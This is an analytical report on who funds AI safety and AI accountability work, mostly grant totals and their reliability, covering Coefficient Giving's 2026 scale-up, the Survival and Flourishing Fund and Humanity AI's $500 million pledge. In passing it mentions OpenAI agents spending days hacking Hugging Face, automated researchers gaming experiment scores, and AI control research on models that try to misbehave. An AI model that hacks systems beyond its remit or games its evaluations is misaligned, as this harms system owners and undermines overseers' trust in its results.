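The best evidence on how ChatGPT affected foundations' thinking comes from Europe. In June 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which then pooled money from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations, published a review of who was funding work on AI and society. In February its staff had surveyed the organisations it funded. A researcher interviewed 11 European foundations that did not yet belong to the fund, and the team studied 32 more using public information. A programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation described the situation in the United States.

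The fund concluded that ChatGPT and the press coverage that followed had been "helping this cause considerably". Foundations that worked on education, migration or the media could suddenly see how AI related to their work. An interviewee at Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations, said the excitement about generative AI helped "immensely" to make the case to funders. The organisation had chosen digital change as one of three big challenges for its next five years, and had found about 23 members that already worked on it or might.

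The fund wrote that interest was growing but "not translating into funding streams sufficiently quickly". Few of the foundations named AI in their programmes, and most filed related work under democracy. Some had trustees who disliked risk, or staff who thought they needed a computer scientist to judge an application. One programme manager wanted to fund work on AI, disinformation and extremism among young immigrants but did not expect to persuade the foundation's leaders, who feared it would dilute their mission. The war in Ukraine, climate change and inflation were also competing for the same budgets.

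These findings may be biased, because the fund was looking for new members and had an obvious interest in showing that the field needed more money. Many of the foundations it approached never replied, and those that did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. But their replies would tend to make European philanthropy look keener on AI than it was, so the finding that money moved slowly is fairly safe, at least up to the middle of 2023. The review was too early to include changes by foundations that took a year or two to revise their plans.

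### Sorting out the causes

FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so any comparison of AI safety funding before and after the release also reflects the loss of a major donor. People in the field had expected the FTX Future Fund to give hundreds of millions of dollars to long-term causes in the following years. The loss of that money alone could explain why total funding fell in 2023. Former FTX applicants also turned to the remaining funds, so the rush of applications that year is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than it first appears.

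Donors' wealth was changing at the same time. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022 and then nearly tripled in 2023. In 2022, Open Philanthropy began requiring grants to do more good per dollar. By 2024 Moskovitz was richer and could afford more AI grants, whether or not ChatGPT had worried him. But the share price does not explain why AI grants fell in 2023, unless budgets lagged it by about a year.

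New laws gave funders a reason to act by a particular date. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the ten foundations made their announcement, and the foundations adopted the vice president's five aims. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and advocates needed money while legislators were still negotiating it. ChatGPT made these debates more urgent, so its effect on funding is hard to separate from theirs.

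Several of these changes clearly began before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy already supported AI policy, and leading effective altruists already wanted AI to get a bigger share of the movement's resources. ChatGPT probably did not cause the decline in US grants against algorithmic bias either. When the MacArthur programme manager described that decline to the European AI & Society Fund, ChatGPT had been out for about half a year at most, very little time for several foundations to reverse their plans because of it.

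The most prominent AI warning of 2023 came from an organisation that already had philanthropic funding. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Open Philanthropy had awarded the centre $5.16 million in November 2022, and had almost certainly been considering the grant before ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. The centre existed before ChatGPT, which gave the statement a much larger audience.

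Among funders, European foundations and Omidyar give ChatGPT, or generative AI more broadly, the most credit. The European foundations said it helped them win arguments with colleagues and other donors, and Omidyar built a programme around the technology. In their joint announcement, the ten foundations mention generative AI only in passing and emphasise work they had supported for years much more. For AI safety, the best evidence of an effect is the shift towards policy that Campos and Schiff describe, together with Tallinn's change of priorities in 2023.

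ChatGPT probably changed what funders discussed, and what some of them supported, well before it increased the amount they gave. Omidyar, which already had staff working on technology, took a year to announce its programme, and Humanity AI took almost three. If other foundations were as slow as those in the European review, most of the effect on their grants would not have appeared by the end of 2024.

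## Who pays for work on catastrophic AI risk today?

Funding for AI safety was not growing at the end of 2024, but it grew over the next two years. Coefficient Giving, already the largest funder, more than doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects nearly to triple them in 2026. Most of the smaller funders have grown as well. Few of them are new. Longview dates from 2018, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Swiss funder Macroscopic date from 2019. The main newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which made no AI safety grants in 2025.

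### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. The total rose to $351 million in 2025 and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

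These totals leave out biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of the post. They also leave out global health, farm animals and Coefficient's other causes. They may or may not include AI policy. Coefficient's description of the totals doesn't mention it, but one of its examples is a grant that Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance work, helped recommend.

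Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, while McAleese found only $63.6 million in the incomplete public database. Coefficient may also define the field more broadly than he did. With Coefficient's figure, the three funders in his table gave about $185 million that year instead of $81 million. This doesn't show that funding has grown since 2022, because Coefficient has not given an equivalent figure for that year.

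Coefficient Giving didn't foresee how fast its AI giving would grow in 2026. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might do more good by helping to create organisations that could absorb larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Two months later, Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone.

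One reason for the hurry is that Coefficient's leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They point to AI agents that write software, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue and their own daily use of the technology. Berger, who had long been sceptical, wrote in March that people who expected AI to advance quickly had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

Coefficient also expects many new donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's estimate that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, which Anthropic has since done. Coefficient reasons that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It wants them to be large enough by then to use the new donations well.

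This second reason would justify spending early even if AI progress slowed. But Coefficient acknowledges that nobody knows how much new money will come, or when. If little comes, groups that have doubled or tripled in size will depend on Coefficient to keep paying their staff.

### What Coefficient's largest grants buy

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

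Resolution's founders think AI systems can now make real progress on the theory of alignment, so the grant pays for a great deal of computing as well as mathematicians and engineers. They prefer theory partly because it is easier to check. A proof is either valid or not, whereas an automated researcher can improve its score on an experiment without learning anything useful.

Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution will regrant some of the base to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient confirmed the award six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only initial funder.

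Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. It plans to roughly triple its capacity and also study the economics of AI.

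Coefficient now works quickly, as it did with a smaller grant of $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner. It approved the grant twelve days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

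These four grants come to about $308 million, nearly a third of the expected total for 2026. Most of that money will pay for work in later years, so the billion dollars is a poor guide to what researchers will spend in 2026. Some of it will also buy the same kind of work at a higher price. Coefficient encourages the groups it supports to budget for more computing and higher salaries, and Resolution says it pays well above the norm at nonprofits and universities.

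Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies. The Against Malaria Foundation will get the shares, according to its *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to ensure that Coefficient makes policy grants without a financial interest in the companies that new laws would affect.

### Is Coefficient short of staff?

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that Coefficient had too few people to investigate grants. He said each new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

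A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. The fund hires evaluators for a month or two, who send millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't. The commenter also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including Palisade and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

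Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have gaps in their budgets for several reasons. Some want money from other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient. Others could use more money, but not as well as Coefficient's other candidates could. Some are waiting for staff to review their case. New staff would also spend much of their time identifying organisations that should exist and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

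The reply explains why part-time evaluators couldn't replace Coefficient's staff. It is less convincing about the groups stuck waiting, since a few temporary evaluators could presumably have shortened the queue. Moskovitz has since also tried the other method by giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage lists its giving as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The 2024 figure is about double the $19.9 million McAleese counted for that year, perhaps because it includes grants outside the main round.

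About 86% of the 2025 money, or roughly $29 million, went to organisations working on AI. Biosecurity received about 7%, and the rest went to other subjects, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. Several recipients work on more than one subject, so the AI share could be from 82% to 89%.

Much of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was still uncertain when the fund announced it. Recipients already had $6.15 million, but another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Matching pledges made up almost $1.4 million of MIRI's $1.6 million. Applicants who agreed to matching had a better chance because the fund's algorithm took account of the outside money they would have to attract. The fund hoped matching would make them less dependent on a single donor.

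In 2026 Tallinn provided $34.1 million of the main round and Moskovitz $29 million. Tallinn's share was almost exactly what the fund had recommended on his behalf the year before, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round has three tracks, each with its own evaluators. Evaluators in the Freedom Track look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, those in the Fairness Track for ways to use AI to help people with little power, and those in the Main Track for anything that serves the fund's wider aims. The results differed greatly from the fund's estimates.

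| 2026 main round | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10m–$20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2m–$4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–$4m | $8.02m |
| Average of all evaluators | none given | $10.40m |

The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $31 million, nearly eight times the top of the track's estimate, but not necessarily for projects about freedom. Evaluators can recommend eligible applications from any track, and the donors decide how far to trust each evaluator. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, including almost all of MIRI's grant. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million that year, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. A track's total therefore mainly reflects how much the donors relied on its evaluators.

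Tallinn's published priorities are more confrontational than Coefficient's. He wants to restrict AI through liability laws, speed limits, off-switches and certificates for data centres, though he also supports safety research and useful applications. The fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies check each other for security problems before releasing a system. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it.

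Results from three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, were due in November 2026. The fund expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million in each. The climate and animal welfare rounds were also open to projects that did not involve AI.

### Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis

Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. On a recruitment page it later took down, Longview set a target of $200 million for 2026, which it expected would make it the second-largest funder in the field. Longview may exceed that target, because its running total for AI since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026.

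Longview mainly advises clients, so little of its giving is listed publicly. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025.

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The 2026 figure also covers animal welfare and work on reason and democracy, so the amount for AI safety will be smaller. Within AI safety, it funds work on preventing misuse and, more unusually, on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems themselves could be harmed.

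The Astralis Foundation gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months. By August 2026 it had raised the year's total to more than $60 million and was aiming for about $100 million. These figures come from a job advertisement, and Astralis publishes no totals on its own site. It pays mainly for policy work and for building expertise in Europe and Asia. Its recipients include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which both also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

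Astralis and Macroscopic also ran a joint call for proposals, worth about $10 million, on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. According to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, such countries have some influence because they supply parts of the chip industry and host data centres. They could also test AI systems independently or check that the great powers were keeping to an agreement.

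### Faster rounds and academic research

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, announced a platform called Lightcone Commons. It uses much the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund but is meant to take less of everyone's time, and eventually to run a funding round every month. Evaluators rank the projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. If several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

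The first round was supposed to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November the organisers expected about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much, and Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. At the start of November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of recipients, but at least one recipient, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, had announced its $275,000 grant.

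JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants. Nobody has published its yearly totals. Manifund lists $40 million for 2026 in its table of funders, based on private conversations, but estimates $25 million in its grants database. The fund has also contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for research.

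Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for academic research. It gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025 and later chose another 21, but did not publish their total cost. In 2026 it invited proposals on trustworthy AI, on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) and on the safety of many AI agents acting together. It had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of the programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

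### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in nine years. It had already shrunk, making 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, compared with 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024.

The fund's outgoing lead explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. AI safety had few other funders in 2017 but now had many, and the fund's managers had other work that they thought mattered more. The grants they were most excited about were also often the hardest to make, because funding individuals, companies or work close to politics created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, the lead had begun to avoid considering such grants.

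The lead also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The lead thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice important ideas that others had overlooked, and that full-time grantmakers rarely had enough contact with research to do that. This differs from Muehlhauser's view, though perhaps less than it seems, because he wanted much of his new staff's time to go into strategy and new organisations, which also depends on seeing what others have missed.

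About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor that EA Funds launched with a full-time head. The new fund will rarely give more than $300,000. Its founders argue that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a project starts, and that many larger funders don't make grants of that size.

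BlueDot Impact now makes many of the smallest grants. By November 2026 it had given an average of about $3,000 each to 1,181 people or projects, and about $59,000 each to 95 people changing careers. These grants totaled $9.15 million, about a seventeenth of Coefficient's single award to Resolution.

Ordinary donors have fewer choices than before. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and its private funds require gifts of more than $100,000. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, has removed the Emerging Challenges Fund from its platform. It says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot rely on its old evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge that fund's successor.

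### Research, policy and field-building

Coefficient Giving has moved towards technical research. It reports technical AI safety grants of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, a rise from 27% to 45% of the wider totals of $168 million and $351 million. Berger attributes the shift to more capable AI models, which made safety experiments more practical, so that money and people, rather than ideas, became the main limits. Coefficient hasn't published a similar breakdown of the remaining $194 million for 2025.

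The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans the other way. Grouping its 2025 recipients by their main work gives roughly these amounts:

- $13 million to $17 million for policy and public advocacy
- $7 million for technical research
- $4.5 million for training, journalism, meeting places and other field-building

The range for policy depends on whether the total includes two large recipients. The AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop, and MIRI began as a research institute but now works mostly on policy and public warnings. Many of the other recipients do several kinds of work, and nearly all the grants are general support that they can spend on any of it. Still, even the lower figure for policy is about twice the amount that went to technical research.

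The largest policy grants included $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which is known for its opinion polls, and $1 million for a centre on technology and security at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. For technical work, Palisade received $1.1 million and the research nonprofit FAR.AI received $0.9 million.

Coefficient's priorities outweigh the Survival and Flourishing Fund's because Coefficient is so much larger. Its technical grants in 2025 were more than four times everything the Fund recommended that year. Schmidt Sciences funds research and Astralis mainly funds policy, but neither is big enough to change the overall split much. The largest uncertainty is how much Coefficient and Longview's clients spend on policy, since Coefficient doesn't publish a total for it and Longview gives no breakdown.

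### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund updated its estimates for each funder on 1 November 2026. The 2026 column is a forecast for the full year.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
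| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m |
| Jan Beckers' fund | no figure | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.2m | $4m |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** |

Coefficient accounts for $409 million of $566 million in 2025 (72%) and $1,000 million of $1,852 million in 2026 (54%). Its share falls, although its own giving more than doubles, because the other funders' giving grows faster.

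Coefficient's 2025 share is probably a little too high. Manifund's figure of $409 million covers two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers the share to 69%. The table also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which probably gave around $20 million, and omits the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million. Adding both lowers the share further, to about 66%.

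The 2026 estimate, by contrast, could easily understate Coefficient's share, because several of the other funders' figures are targets or ceilings. If Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis reach only half of theirs, Coefficient's share will be 61%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also a rough estimate, and without it the share would be 62%. Most of the apparent decline in dependence on one funder therefore comes from money that others have not yet given.

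Double counting makes less difference. Besides the overlap between Coefficient and BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Leaving out BlueDot and Manifund would raise Coefficient's 2026 share by only half a percentage point. Coefficient and Longview, which both advise wealthy donors, could overlap more, but neither publishes enough to check.

The table also mixes different kinds of figures. Coefficient's billion is in commitments, often for several years, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million is mostly in recommendations. The table leaves out governments and companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, which has promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years.

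Counting donors instead of funds makes the money look slightly more concentrated. If Good Ventures supplies nearly all of Coefficient's billion dollars, as Muehlhauser expected, then adding Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million for Lightcone Commons brings his and Tuna's share to about 56%. Tallinn also supports both smaller funds. An organisation with grants from all three funders could therefore get most of its income from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune and Tallinn's.

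Some organisations have a wider mix of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences alongside Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main sources of the money FAR.AI raised in 2025. But in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth both depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink several of the budgets in the table at once.

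## Who pays for work on present harms and public oversight of AI today?

No single funder dominates work on near-term harms and public-interest technology the way Coefficient dominates AI safety. Much of the money comes from American foundations that also support the arts, education, workers' rights or democracy, and they often fund work on AI through those wider programmes. In October 2025 ten of them pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI, their largest joint pledge so far. Most of that money still has no publicly named recipient.

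### What the ten foundations promised

Six of the ten had also joined the $200 million announcement of 2023: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and Omidyar Network. The other four are the Doris Duke and Mellon foundations, which support the arts and humanities; the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education; and the Siegel Family Endowment, which funds work on technology and society. MacArthur and Omidyar co-chair the group, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

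Humanity AI has five themes:

- democracy, including free expression and openness about how institutions use AI
- education
- humanities and culture, especially protecting artists' work from theft
- labour and the economy
- security

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the launch that each member must make grants under at least one theme. A foundation that already funds schools or artists can therefore meet the requirement without leaving its own field. The security theme is especially broad. The MacArthur Foundation gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, while Omidyar Network mentions risks to climate and energy. Neither mentions the loss of human control over advanced AI.

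Humanity AI's members give money in two ways. They make "aligned" grants, which their own staff choose and their own budgets cover. They can also pay into a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors. A steering committee of funders sets the direction, and a wider group of funders helps plan both kinds of grant, according to *Executive Director*, a Humanity AI job advertisement from January 2026.

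The job was not filled until late July, when it went to Beth Goldberg, who had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free and open-source technology. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) mentions her work with residents and officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on a large digital town hall that used AI. By the time she arrived, Humanity AI was more than nine months old and the pooled fund had made its first grants.

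### The first pooled grants

In May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million in new grants". Only $8 million of this had recipients.

| Part of the announcement | Amount | Recipient chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten grants of $500,000 | $5m | yes |
| AI Civics project | $3m | yes |
| Open call for proposals | $10m | no |
| **Total** | **$18m** | |

The $8 million is a commitment. The $10 million was still a pledge, because nobody could even apply for it until September.

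The Ford Foundation's version of the announcement mentions twelve recipients but lists only ten grants of $500,000 each. The other two recipients are probably Data & Society, a research institute that leads AI Civics, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. They will start by holding discussions in libraries around the country about how communities can influence the way AI is made and used. The announcement doesn't say how they will divide the $3 million.

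Several of the ten are established critics of the technology industry. AI Now will use its grant for policy research on AI's effects on workers, the climate and government. TechEquity campaigns on the industry's economic harms. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute connects researchers with the communities they study. The Center for Democracy and Technology lobbies on civil liberties, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice seeks redress for people harmed by digital systems.

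The other five do different things. The Pulitzer Center trains and supports journalists who report on AI. Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that are adopting AI, especially poorer ones. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to explore how people remember the past. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with academics, campaigners and the media. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, will produce policy ideas and promote public discussion.

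Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* presents all of these grants as a way of shifting power from technology companies to the public, and says that "these aren't grants for thought pieces". That description fits the TechEquity grant reasonably well, but it fits the Council on Foreign Relations grant less well, since that one pays for ideas, analysis and discussion.

Every grant is the same size, so the funders probably agreed on a list and split the money evenly, without working out what each group needed. The announcement gives no end dates. A grant of $500,000 could pay for about three experienced researchers for a year, or one for three years, so without dates it is hard to judge how much extra work the money will buy.

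### An open call for community projects

In an open call, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for the $10 million between 10 September and 21 October. The call covers the education, labour and culture themes, but not democracy or security. Humanity AI does not appear to have named any winners by early December.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the fund could support between 10 and 133 projects. It has not set aside money for grants of any particular size, and it will pay each grant in full at the start where possible. Individuals may also apply if a registered charity handles the money for them.

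Projects must be "community-led", meaning that the people most affected by AI decide on the goals and drive the work. They can do one of three things:

- influence the rules for AI, for example through an assembly of teachers that writes guidelines for schools
- build datasets, audits or other AI infrastructure that a community controls
- resist AI that a community doesn't want, as when workers challenge surveillance by their employer

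The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular tools or do research without community action. A university team that wanted to audit hiring software would therefore have little chance of funding on its own, but it might succeed as the junior partner of a trade union whose members the software had rejected. If a project uses AI models, Humanity AI will favour open-source models and "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run, over models that a company keeps to itself.

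These terms give unions, teachers' groups and arts organisations access to money that usually goes to specialists. They also leave specialist watchdogs dependent on funders who already know them, since the MacArthur Foundation isn't accepting unsolicited proposals for its technology programme.

### How much of the $500 million is new?

Humanity AI has published no breakdown of the $500 million by member and no figure for what the ten foundations were spending on AI before. Without that earlier figure, outsiders cannot calculate the increase in spending.

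MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* promises "more than $500 million in new investments". This could mean that the foundations will spend $500 million more than they otherwise would have. It could equally mean that they will approve $500 million of new grants from their ordinary budgets. A renewed grant to an existing recipient would count only under the second reading.

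The sums are small enough for the second reading to be plausible. An equal split would require $10 million a year from each member of Humanity AI. Ford's technology programme already had a regular budget of $14 million a year in 2021, although some of that went to subjects such as broadband. Ford now has an endowment of $16 billion, so its legal minimum payout is roughly $800 million a year, and $10 million would be little more than 1% of that. The same amount would be a much bigger commitment for the Kapor Foundation or Mozilla, so the real split is probably uneven.

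The pooled fund is the part most likely to involve new spending, since it didn't exist before, but it may be quite small. Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* lists a grant of $2.3 million for Humanity AI, approved in 2025 and covering 60 months. If all ten members gave the same amount, the pool would have $23 million for five years. It has already awarded or set aside $18 million, which would leave $5 million for salaries and every later round. Other members have probably given more than Packard, or expect to add money later. Even if the average contribution were five times Packard's, the pool would hold $115 million, less than a quarter of the $500 million pledge. Most of the pledge will therefore almost certainly consist of grants that members choose themselves.

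Some of these grants will at least be new to the field of AI. An arts foundation, for example, may never have made a grant to protect illustrators from AI companies before. But it could take the money from its other arts grants, such as those to theatres or museums.

MacArthur had announced $10 million of aligned grants by February 2026. With the pool's $8 million, that makes $18 million in grants with named recipients, or 3.6% of the pledge. Nearly a quarter of the five years (14 months) had passed by December. These figures don't prove the foundations are behind, because no one publishes a combined list of aligned grants and the total must be incomplete. But they do mean the $500 million is best read as a forecast of what ten foundations will spend on work related to AI, including an unknown amount they would have spent anyway.

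### MacArthur's grants

The MacArthur Foundation says it has a technology programme because AI companies are "ultimately beholden to investors, not the public". It says it is putting more money into research on independent testing and auditing, which it believes make AI safer and protect people's rights. It also funds journalism about AI's effects.

Its first grants under Humanity AI have a different emphasis. They went to eight organisations.

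| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2m | work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2m | advice to decision-makers on AI policy |
| London School of Economics | $2m | a global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1m | international talks on shared AI problems |
| Pulitzer Center | $1m | a network of journalists who investigate AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1m | meetings and research on AI, jobs and the economy |
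| Data & Society | $0.5m | civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $0.5m | AI infrastructure for civil society |

Four of these grants, worth $4.5 million together, pay largely for forums, meetings and public conversations. None is described as money for testing or auditing an AI system, although the Pulitzer Center's journalists investigate particular uses of AI. MacArthur calls the eight grants representative of its aligned grantmaking, so it may well be funding more audits elsewhere in its technology programme. Still, the programme's description would probably lead an auditor to expect more funding for audits than this list shows.

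At least $3 million of the $10 million is for work on national security or geopolitics, counting only the grants to AI Now and New America. MacArthur treats this work as exploratory and wants human rights and accountability considered in debates about military and international uses of AI. Open Philanthropy also started CSET to work on AI and national security, so both streams of funding support work in this area.

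Humanity AI says its work focuses on the United States, and its open call accepts only projects for American communities. Aligned grants follow the member's own rules, so the London School of Economics could receive one.

MacArthur is also planning a separate programme, called AI Opportunity, to widen the range of people who create and benefit from AI. It will concentrate on the economy and the workforce, so it could favour applications of AI over organisations that scrutinise it.

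### Ford, Omidyar and the same few recipients

Ford's recent AI grants are smaller than MacArthur's. Its latest grant to the Algorithmic Justice League is a little under $400,000 a year, and its one-year grant to AI Now is about the same size. Both groups existed long before Humanity AI, and both grants cover subjects Ford was funding years earlier.

AI Now is an example of how much the foundations' lists of grantees overlap. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Ford promised it $367,500, MacArthur $2 million and the pooled fund $500,000, a total of almost $2.9 million. It had also received money from the Ethics and Governance of AI fund in 2017 and from Omidyar in 2023. The Pulitzer Center got $1.5 million from MacArthur and the pooled fund, and Data & Society got $500,000 from MacArthur and its share of the $3 million for AI Civics.

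Funders have sensible reasons for choosing these groups, because they have a record that a programme officer can check and few others have staff who understand both AI and public policy. But the funding is less secure than it would be from three separate funders. Ford and MacArthur are both founding partners of Humanity AI, so if either lost interest in the subject, AI Now could lose a direct grant and Humanity AI's pool could shrink at the same time.

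Omidyar Network tends to make smaller grants. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*, a profile that draws on tax filings, puts the fund's median grant at $100,000, with half of all grants between $25,000 and $200,000. These figures include many grants unrelated to AI, but they suggest that a $500,000 grant from the pool is large by Omidyar's standards. Omidyar does not take unsolicited proposals for its generative AI programme, so the Humanity AI open call was the more obvious way to seek funding for a group that Omidyar doesn't already know.

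### Smaller grants in Europe

The European AI & Society Fund has grown since its 2023 review, when it had 14 member foundations and supported 30 organisations. Its *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners, 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 27 countries. The fund distributed €2.4 million of new money in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. That is much less than MacArthur gave to AI Now and Brookings alone.

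In 2025 the fund received a record 325 proposals for grants to hold people and companies accountable for misusing AI, and it chose 15. About three quarters of the applicants were social justice groups whose main work is not technology, which fits the fund's wish to involve the people AI affects most. Winning projects deal with workers' rights, the environmental damage data centres cause, and the use of AI to profile Black and migrant communities.

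The fund's other main type of grant, called Build, supports an organisation's regular work over a longer period. The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* lists nine of these from January 2026, each lasting two years. They range from €80,000 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that will follow EU policy in Brussels, to €200,000 for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They total about €1.14 million, and the average of about €63,000 a year per group might pay for one member of staff.

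Seven of the nine descriptions mention the EU's AI Act. Advocates needed money to influence the law's wording before it passed, and now they need it to make sure that regulators apply it. The Irish group will press for regulators and human rights bodies to share information, and European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, will monitor enforcement in individual countries and bring complaints and lawsuits. The consumer organisation ANEC's €118,800 will help it send experts to the committees writing the technical standards that help determine what "trustworthy" AI means in practice.

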